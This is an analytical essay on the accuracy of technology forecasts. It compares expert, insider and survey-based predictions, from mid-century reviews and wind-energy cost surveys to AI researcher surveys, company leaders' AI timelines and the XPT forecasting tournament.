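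Kahn and Wiener were generalists on most of the list, but some of their worst forecasts were on familiar subjects. Two of the four lowest-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, but the other two, about nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defense, were close to Kahn's own work on nuclear strategy. Nobody asked specialists about the same 100 innovations in 1967, so it is impossible to say whether specialists would have done better.

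Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to describe events that eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Carie Mullins, a co-author, also wrote an extended report on this research for the US Defense Department. In it, she warned against forecasts without dates, measures or testable events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

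Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger review of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and managed to check 435 of them. Those based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from experts 16%. The figure for experts is weak evidence against specialists because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. According to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, one member of that panel predicted control over gravity, and the panel's estimate of when the world would have 8 billion people was about 80 years too late.

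The comparison is also between forecasting methods, and specialists can use any of them. NASA, which has many specialists, extrapolated trends in *Outlook for Space*, and 19 of the report's 28 forecasts succeeded. The result therefore supports extrapolating trends more than relying on generalists.

Mullins's data do not support the earlier conclusion about "whether" and "when" either. In the sample used for the statistical tests, only 19 of the 58 events forecast by experts had happened at all, compared with 52 of the 78 forecast from quantitative trends. The data also do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess, because the test was only whether any method did significantly worse than one. Experts in that sample succeeded 17% of the time, which is not significantly worse than the estimated 21% for guessing but is no evidence that they did better.

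Kott and Perconti found a much higher success rate. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a policy analyst's book and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, with four to ten scoring each one. Some forecasts contradicted each other. One was that an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy another aircraft, and another was that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the forecasters, partly because they had removed the writers' caveats and because a novelist's main aim is to entertain.

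| Review | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American, made 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Happened near the forecast date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, on six subjects | Happened near the forecast date | 35% overall, 37% on technology |
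| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The scoring rules explain part of the spread. For Fye and colleagues and for Mullins, "near" normally meant within 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success if the technology was available by 2020. One forecast they scored, made in 1999, was that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks targets for guided weapons. American drones had them by 2001. That is a success under Kott and Perconti's rule but a failure under the 30% rule, which would have required a date between about 2014 and 2026.

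Kott and Perconti's rule is lenient in other ways. They accepted a working prototype or an experimental system anywhere in the world, and they did not penalize forecasters for missing technologies that did appear. Even so, the difference between subjects is probably real, because two separate reviews found it. Kott and Perconti's average was 87% for technologies that mainly handle information and 65% for those with mainly physical effects. In Albright's review, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than 50% in other fields. Albright attributes this to the steady trends computing already had in 1967. A specialist in computing may therefore have a better record than a specialist in weapons just because computing is easier to forecast.

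Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can learn much from these reviews, partly because so many of the original forecasts were vague. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. The forecasters seldom gave probabilities, often had little incentive to be accurate, and rarely answered the same questions as other forecasters. Muehlhauser also finds the random-guess baselines in the Fye and Mullins studies unconvincing, and Kott and Perconti's 76% has no baseline to compare it with.

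### Choosing a reference class

Knowing these frequencies should improve a forecast, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Reference classes were only one part of the Good Judgment Project's short course, and the questions were geopolitical, so the trial does not show how much reference classes contributed or whether they help with forecasting technology. Farmer and Lafond's error estimates for cost forecasts are more relevant because they drew on the records of many technologies, and they proved largely accurate.

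Neither result shows that training in history makes people better forecasters. A historian may know a dozen inventions in great detail without knowing how many similar ones failed. A statistician with a good table of past cases might know more that is useful for forecasting.

The main objection to reference classes is that for a new technology, the choice of class can determine the forecast. Newcomb's article, for example, did reason from history. He rejected the argument that, since people had seen many wonders, nothing was impossible. He thought it did not apply to "a wonder long sought and never found", and he compared flight to three ancient problems, including squaring the circle, that mathematicians had proved impossible to solve. Nobody had spent centuries trying to invent the railway or the telegraph. Someone else could have classed flight with things that animals already do, or with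 machines that would work once engines were lighter, and reached the opposite conclusion.

A forecaster who is unsure can average the classes:

Forecast = w × (base rate in class A) + (1 − w) × (base rate in class B)

If class A implies a 2% chance and class B a 60% chance, the forecast is 31% with equal weights, 8% if class A gets nine-tenths of the weight, and 54% if class B does. People who disagreed about which class to use would now disagree about how to weight them. The same problem arises with real data. An unmanned tank is both a physical weapon and a piece of information technology, and Kott and Perconti's success rates for those two groups differ by 22 percentage points. They acknowledge that some forecasts did not fit neatly into any of their categories.

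Choosing a good historical comparison often takes technical knowledge. Newcomb knew that birds fly, but he thought the condor was near the size limit for flight. An engineer who knew how much power a gasoline engine could produce for its weight would have had a reason to reject that limit, and also to reject the comparison of human flight to squaring the circle. Ord similarly warns about using the atomic bomb as a guide to later technologies such as AI. People can learn about dangers and strategies from the bomb's history that they might otherwise miss, but the bomb came out of a world war and competing national programs, and a forecaster has to judge how much those differences matter.

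## Inside knowledge and optimism among people close to a technology

The Wright brothers were closer than Simon Newcomb to the question of when people would fly. He knew more mathematics, but in 1901 they were testing gliders, and that work bore directly on the question. Closeness is a matter of degree. If the question is the future cost of floating wind turbines, an engineer who designs the floats works on the exact problem, and one who designs turbines for use on land works in the same field. An energy journalist only follows the field, and most people don't follow it. Closeness also depends on the question, since the float designer may have no special knowledge of whether governments will subsidize the turbines.

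People close to a technology often expect faster progress than others do. This may be because they know more, or because optimists choose the work and then want it to succeed. A policymaker should give insiders' forecasts extra weight if they know more, but should expect progress to take longer than they say if they are just optimists. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, also suggests the planning fallacy as an explanation, meaning people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. For example, an engineer who wrongly expects to finish a new kind of reactor in five years will also expect the world to have one by then.

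### How selection creates a gap

Selection alone can produce a large gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts, without inside knowledge or wishful thinking. Suppose nobody knows more than anyone else about when a technology will arrive, and people's guesses range evenly from 10 to 50 years. Those who expect it within 30 years think it is worth a career and join the field, and the rest stay out. The median guess is then 20 years among insiders and 40 among outsiders.

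In this example, each group's median is 10 years from the overall median of 30. Real fields attract far less than half the population, so most of the distortion is in the insiders' median. If only the most optimistic tenth join, their guesses run from 10 to 14 years, with a median of 12, while the outsiders' median is 32.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this reasoning to AI and says the bias is a problem when some groups make more forecasts than others. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had on record targeted AI researchers of some kind. If 80% of the forecasts in the first example came from insiders, the combined median would be 22.5 years instead of 30.

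A selected group can still be right. If the technology arrives after 12 years, the optimistic tenth will have made excellent forecasts by luck, so one success can't show that insiders know more. Correctly predicting which technologies will advance quickly and which will disappoint would be better evidence, because general optimism doesn't help with that.

### A misread spreadsheet

One study seemed to show that experts and non-experts make the same forecasts about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analyzed 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, from a collection of statements going back to the 1950s. Graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put the date 16 to 25 years ahead.

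But the public version of their data does not record who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a column about how each person arrived at a date. The column has eight possible values, including "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" seems to cover both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions have that label and 33 do not, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts. They agreed that the finding rested on a mistake.

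As a result, some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an expert.

Mislabeling people as experts or non-experts makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose 60% of experts and 20% of non-experts expect AI within 25 years, the groups are the same size, and a third of the labels in each are wrong. The measured shares would be 47% and 33%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 13. Of the 95 entries, Grace found only about 10 with obviously doubtful labels, though another 30 were doubtful for other reasons. The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts and non-experts agreed, without showing that they disagreed.

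Armstrong and Sotala also noted that the expert predictions looked much like 15 earlier ones that had already failed. This comparison was weak even without the labeling error, because only predictions of early dates could have failed by 2012. For example, a 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050 could not yet have been proved wrong.

### Two decades between neighboring fields

AI Impacts divided the people in an edited version of the same dataset into four groups: researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median year in which each group expected human-level AI. After Grace found the error, Armstrong calculated what share of each group's predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead and what share were more than 75 years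 ahead.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median year | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". His percentages must cover more statements than the counts in the table, since 47% of six futurists is not a whole number. The sorting was also quick and relied mostly on one person's knowledge of the fields.

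The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than the median for other AI researchers, so a survey's result could shift by that much depending on which group it sampled. AI researchers also disagreed widely among themselves. About a quarter of their predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead and nearly another quarter were more than 75 years ahead, so many of them must be very wrong. Armstrong and Sotala had made the same point about experts contradicting each other, and it does not depend on the column they misread.

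Grace compared the shapes of the distributions, but every explanation fitted them about equally well. For example, if AI researchers' guesses ranged evenly from 10 to 50 years, the middle 50% would run from 20 to 40. If AGI researchers were just the more optimistic half, the middle 50% of their guesses would run from 15 to 25 years. If they were typical AI researchers who halved every estimate because of the planning fallacy, it would run from 10 to 20. In both cases the gap between the groups widens toward the later dates, as it does in the real data, from about five years among the earliest predictions to at least 60 among the latest. Real knowledge could have the same effect, if working on AGI had taught people that the latest dates were implausible.

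The futurists were further from the work than AI researchers, yet they expected human-level AI 20 years sooner, at about the same time as AGI researchers did. Enthusiasm therefore seems to explain the optimism of the people closest to a technology better than inside knowledge does, although the group of futurists was tiny. AI Impacts also mentions a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers.

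Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because even the earliest median is 2031. AI's progress up to 2026 makes the AGI researchers' forecast of 2033 look much more plausible than 2101, but it would do so even if they were optimists who got lucky. Researchers could learn more by asking students for forecasts before they choose a specialty and again after several years of work. If future AGI researchers were already more optimistic as students, selection would explain at least part of the gap. Any optimism they gained on the job would come from either what they had learned or attachment to the project.

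### Experts who rate their own knowledge highly

The same pattern appears in other technologies. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) examined a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Both used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Participants also rated their own knowledge of each topic, and those who rated it more highly tended to be more optimistic. Among those who gave themselves the highest ratings, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration.

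Top-rated experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities, which suggests that having a stake in the outcome matters, not just knowledge, although people in business may also know more about what is about to reach the market. Tichy attributes experts' optimism to their involvement in the work and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to adopt it. That tendency would help explain why the optimism was greatest for the least pioneering innovations and for organizational ones, where invention is presumably a smaller part of the difficulty.

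However, experts who are more optimistic than their colleagues are not necessarily too optimistic, because those colleagues may be too cautious. Tichy wrote only four years after the Austrian survey, too early to check most long-range forecasts. He recommends panels that mix experts with different degrees and kinds of knowledge, which makes sense whichever group is biased.

### Leading experts on wind power

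Wind power provides a test with known outcomes. The 2015 survey of 163 wind specialists included 22 "leading experts", who were among 42 people that a core group of wind specialists had picked because they considered them uniquely qualified (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016, *Forecasting Wind Energy Costs and Cost Drivers*). The other 141 respondents also worked on or studied wind energy, so the survey compares an elite with ordinary insiders, not insiders with the public.

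The leading experts expected larger cost reductions. The table compares both groups' median forecasts for 2030 with how far costs had already fallen by 2019, all measured from 2014. "Fixed-bottom" turbines stand on the seabed.

| Type of wind power | Leading experts, by 2030 | Others, by 2030 | Actual fall by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore | 27% | 24% | 28–36% |
| Offshore, fixed-bottom | 35% | 29% | 28–49% |
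| Offshore, floating | 38% | 15% | Too few commercial projects |

Onshore wind costs fell further in five years than even the leading experts had expected over 16 years. The two groups' forecasts differed by three points, which is small compared with how much both underestimated the fall. The groups differed much more on floating turbines, but only six leading experts gave forecasts for those.

Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) report the actual figures in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, where they also score the individual forecasts. Leading experts were significantly more accurate on offshore wind. On onshore wind, people who knew about whole wind systems or markets rather than single components tended to be more accurate, as did people who knew several regions. Whether someone worked for a manufacturer, a developer or a research institute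 made no significant difference.

Breadth of knowledge may therefore matter as much as closeness to the technology. A blade designer is closer to the hardware than a market analyst, but the cost of wind power also depends on financing, installation and competition between suppliers. In the 2015 survey, component specialists were generally the most cautious. They expected the cost of floating wind power to fall by 17% by 2030, while specialists in markets and costs expected a 31% fall.

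Commercial interest didn't always make people optimistic either. For fixed-bottom turbines, equipment manufacturers expected costs to fall by only 9% by 2030, while the companies that develop, finance, build and run wind farms expected a fall of 36%. Perhaps manufacturers were reluctant to tell their customers to expect much lower prices.

The leading experts forecast offshore wind costs more accurately than others did, but this is only weak evidence that they had inside knowledge. Almost everyone underestimated how far costs would fall, so the most optimistic forecasters were bound to do best, whatever the reason for their optimism. Wiser and colleagues found that the more accurate experts had been more optimistic in both their median and low-cost forecasts. The same optimism about a technology that disappointed, such as American nuclear power, would have made their forecasts worse.

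The experts were also too cautious about the technology itself. They expected the typical North American onshore turbine to grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030. By 2019, new American turbines averaged 2.5 megawatts, so 44% of the expected growth had happened in 31% of the time. Wind specialists should know about turbine size, and they had named it as a major source of savings.

In the 2020 survey, leading experts expected only slightly larger cost reductions than the full sample did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Any inside knowledge the 2015 group had may have become common by then. But the organizers also classed a larger share of respondents as leading experts, 55 of 140 compared with 22 of 163 in 2015, which would make the leading experts more like the full sample.

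### Leaders of AI companies

The heads of AI companies can see models that the public cannot, and they benefit financially if people expect fast progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes several of their forecasts. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029.

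How good such forecasts look depends on the scoring rule. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) holds forecasters strictly to their deadlines. By early September 2026, the site had settled five forecasts and counted four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Musk's forecast for 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Amodei's timeframe as "In 3 to 6 months", which left very little room for delay.

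In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that company leaders were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Progress they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

A company leader can miss a predicted deadline and still forecast the pace of progress better than a skeptic. Suppose the leader expects some achievement in six months, the skeptic expects it in ten years, and it takes one year. The skeptic is right that it won't happen within six months, but wrong to think it will take more than two years. The leader's estimate is too short by a factor of two, while the skeptic's is too long by a factor of ten.

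Neither source gives a fair sample of what company leaders have said. AI Forecast Ledger records "the loudest public predictions", which leaves out cautious ones, and it has only five results. Todd's rule about six months is a judgment made in hindsight, not a score. Unlike members of the LEAP panel, leaders seldom attach probabilities to what they say in interviews.

Commercial interest makes a company leader's forecast less informative, but not necessarily wrong. Suppose a policymaker thinks a breakthrough has a 20% chance of arriving within two years. A company leader has a 90% chance of predicting it if it is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't, because the prediction helps to attract investors and staff. The leader's prediction should therefore raise the policymaker's estimate only to 27%. If a researcher with no commercial interest would predict the breakthrough 60% of the time when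 it is coming and 20% when it isn't, their prediction should raise the estimate to 43%. When a leader says that something will take longer than most people expect, the forecast deserves more attention than usual because it goes against the leader's commercial interest.

Access to unreleased models should help most with short forecasts. OpenAI's staff, for example, worked with the experimental model that reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad before the public could use it. If a company's leaders see new abilities four months early, they have a preview of most of the period covered by a six-month forecast, but only about 3% of the period covered by a ten-year forecast. They also decide what their companies build and how much to spend on it, so they can help make some of their own forecasts come true.

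People without such access have also made good forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described unusually fast progress, and events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly, according to figures from the project that Todd cites. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at about $65 billion. The scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, though their median forecasts were for later dates. They followed AI full time but did not run AI companies, and their forecasts were about as close as those of the company leaders.

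## What surveys of AI researchers measure

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* worked on the subject full time, but reports of what "AI experts" expect often rest on much quicker judgments. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites 2047 as the year by which AI researchers see a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task. That date comes from one of many questions in a 2023 survey that took about 15 minutes to complete.

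A quick survey answer is more likely than a considered forecast to be the first number that seems reasonable. Such answers are still useful for learning what researchers believe, but they don't show how well the same researchers could forecast if they had a week to work on it. Inaccurate survey answers are therefore weaker evidence against domain experts than they appear.

### Who answered, and how their answers became one date

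Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. In 2016 and 2022 the team invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more conferences and journals and wrote to about 20,000 people, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016 (21% of those invited), 738 in 2022 (17%) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the December 2024 survey.

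AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against a biased sample. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to respond. Of those who answered the first question, 95% reached the end. Some groups were still less likely to respond. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 16% less likely to take part than the average person invited, and they expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

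A larger survey measures researchers' average opinion more precisely. Going from 738 respondents to 2,778, for example, roughly halves the sampling error. But it doesn't make the opinion more accurate, because a larger sample doesn't correct mistakes that most researchers share.

For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. It then averaged the curves:

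F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability, on person i's curve, that the milestone happens by year t. The published "50% date" is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the median respondent's date.

Both steps require judgment calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Someone who answers 10%, 20% and 40% hasn't said when the probability reaches 50%. A gamma curve that runs close to those three points reaches 50% after about 66 years, but another kind of curve could reach it much earlier or later. Gamma curves also always approach 100%, so they can't represent the view that a milestone may never happen.

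Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. AI Impacts sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It defends the survey by arguing that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own.

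### Every task and every occupation

Grace's team randomly assigned respondents one of two questions about human-level AI. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The team told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

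| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Researchers' forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than their date for tasks, but it is decades later. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a difference that comes from the wording of a question and not from its content.

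The questions may not be equivalent, because only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But this difference explains the gap only if researchers think it quite likely that a war or another disaster will hold up AI for decades. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have forecast adoption when answering the occupations question. But "every task" includes physical tasks, and the instructions ruled out adoption, so anyone who did either misread the question.

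The order of the questions may be a better explanation. Before they gave a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be replaced, and the most common choices were in computing and mathematics. These questions probably made them think about the hardest cases. If so, the people who gave a date for "every task" had not thought about the hardest tasks, and a few extra questions were enough to add decades to the typical answer.

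The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), thinks most respondents made up their answers on the spot. He compares the result to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". Most of those people understood both words but had no settled opinion, so a friendlier or less friendly word could change their answers. Many AI researchers work on something like computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about when machines will be able to do everything.

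On either explanation, most researchers had not worked out the 2047 date beforehand. It is also the earlier of two answers, though people often quote it alone. Grace (2022) acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the headline date "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations.

### Asking for a year or a probability

The team also varied what respondents had to fill in. Half named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance of it happening by fixed dates. These are two ways of describing the same curve, so the results should agree. In 2023 they differed by a factor of two:

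| How the 2023 survey arrived at the date | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents name the year | 17 |
| Every task, respondents give the probability | 34 |
| Every task, both halves combined | 24 |
| Every occupation, both halves combined | 93 |

A 50% chance within 17 years implies a higher chance within 20 years, but the people who gave probabilities put the chance below 50%, on average, until year 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which version of the question gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally.

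The surveys are better at detecting changes in opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Wording cannot explain this change, because the team used the same mix of questions both times. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. But the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. If researchers had derived the date for every task from the dates for specific ones, the two would probably have moved more closely together. They may instead have revised a general impression of AI after ChatGPT launched between the two surveys.

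### The milestone scorecard

Some of the forecasts for specific milestones can now be checked. In 2023 Alexander compared the 2016 survey's median date for each of 32 milestones with the year AI reached it. AI had reached six milestones early and five within about a year of the forecast, and had missed the date for six others. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was that AI still could not beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did so that year. Alexander judged the survey's overall view of progress "just right".

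The 2022 survey did much worse on the same list. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the researchers expected and eight of them outside the 90% range. It had reached some before the survey even took place. A program beat top poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey, met five more milestones that they had thought were four to ten years away. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order.

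Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. If they always answer "about six years", their forecast for a milestone that arrives in 2023 will be one year early if they are asked in 2016 and five years late if they are asked in 2022. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, which would be expected if respondents had kept to their original dates, and six years, which would be expected if they had always given the same number of years. The 2016 survey's success may therefore have been partly luck.

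The 2016 survey's record also looks worse now than it did in 2023. Alexander could not score 15 of the milestones then, because AI had not reached them and their forecast dates had not passed. One was proving theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals, which the respondents expected in 2066. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so this forecast was at least 40 years too late. By comparison, the errors on all six milestones that Alexander counted as early total 26 years. AI has almost certainly also matched the top contestants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, which the respondents expected in 2051.

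The 2022 respondents had moved those two dates to 2037 and 2027. Both changes now look like large corrections in the right direction, though Alexander treated them as outliers that distorted the average change. So the 2022 answers about mathematics contained some information, even if habit explains many of the other answers.

Another 11 milestones, with dates between 2024 and 2026, are harder to score. Speech synthesis almost certainly meets the standard of sounding like a human reading aloud. But the survey counts a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to, whether or not any laboratory tries. Few laboratories have much reason to build a Go program that learns from only as many games as a human champion has played, so the lack of such a program is only weak evidence that it isn't feasible.

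The same problem affects the earlier scores, because Alexander mostly checked what AI had done, not what a laboratory could have done. Some of the six forecasts that seemed too early may have been correct, and the milestones that AI reached may have been feasible sooner. Allowing for this would make the researchers look more cautious than in Alexander's tables. The scoring is also subjective. Alexander counts transcribing speech and building a new view of a scene from video as achieved in the table for 2016 but not in the one for 2022.

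### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2023, Grace's team asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2050. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the 50% date was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

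The forecast was about 28 years too late, but a 50% date does not show how surprised the researchers should have been. If the chance was the same every year and reached 50% in 2054, the probability of a solution within the first 21 months was

1 − 0.5^(1.75 / 29.5) ≈ 4%

Events that good forecasters give a 4% chance happen one time in 25. But in 2016 the researchers also gave dates that were much too late for the other two mathematical milestones, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. The three errors probably have a common cause, though, since progress in mathematics was unusually fast.

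Other groups expected a solution sooner. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. The median forecast from 18 Metaculus users on *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was August 2035, even though that question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. These comparisons are loose because helping with a proof is easier than producing one, and because Metaculus users can update their forecasts long after a survey has closed.

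### Did specialists or people who had thought more do better?

The survey's averages could hide a group of respondents who forecast well. Each person estimated dates for four tasks drawn at random from 39, so a computer-vision researcher might have been asked about folding laundry. About 250 people answered for each task. If one in 20 of them worked on robots, only about 12 of the laundry estimates would have come from roboticists, too few to affect the average much. Researchers could use the survey data to test whether specialists were more accurate, but they would need to pool many tasks whose outcomes are known.

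Grace's team did ask respondents about their own areas, in a way that relied on their experience. They estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. If an area covers a fraction f of the distance in y years and continues at the same speed, the time remaining is

y × (1 − f) / f

At a constant speed, an area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would have 20 years to go. The median projection was 19 years, a little less than the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about every task. These answers are also not very consistent, because half of the projections are longer than 19 years and machines can't do every task until the slowest area is finished. But 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said it had been slower, so assuming a constant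 speed may have made the projections too long.

Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than the others. That gap is nearly as large as the change in the whole group's forecast between 2022 and 2023, and there is no evidence that these researchers knew more about the technology.

There is less evidence about whether thinking harder helps. AI Impacts compared respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines with all respondents. The median answer in both groups was a 5% chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. This may mean that further thought rarely changes people's minds, or that people tend to choose 5% for something unlikely but serious. The question was about danger, so the answers aren't direct evidence about forecasts of dates.

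Todd had written at length about AI timelines but gave only a 7% chance to the Millennium Prize result by December 2027. Researchers answering a short survey gave it a 50% chance by 2054, which also implies about 7% by December 2027 if the yearly chance is constant, so Todd did no better than they did. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas.

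## Accuracy on AI capabilities when both groups answer the same questions

In the XPT, unlike in quick surveys, participants had about four months, from June to October 2022, to work on their forecasts, and domain experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, so their scores are directly comparable. Participants made their last revisions on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

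Participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and domain experts in separate groups, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and people could debate and revise their forecasts again. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The plan was for the two sides to converge on good predictions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, but Karger and colleagues found that neither side changed the other's forecasts much. This makes the groups easier to compare, because their forecasts stayed distinct.

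### Who the tournament's experts were

Accounts of the XPT agree that it had 169 participants but differ on how many were in each group. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the organizers' original report counts 80 experts. The original report is probably right, because its breakdown of the experts adds up to 80: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and nine in climate.

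So at most 32 AI specialists contributed to the experts' AI forecasts, and far fewer answered some of the questions. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* covers questions such as how fast spending on AI would grow. So few AI specialists answered these that the post combines all the experts, about a third of whom specialized in neither AI nor long-run risk. A figure for "XPT experts" on an AI question can therefore include forecasts from virologists. The accuracy results below are for experts answering questions in their own field.

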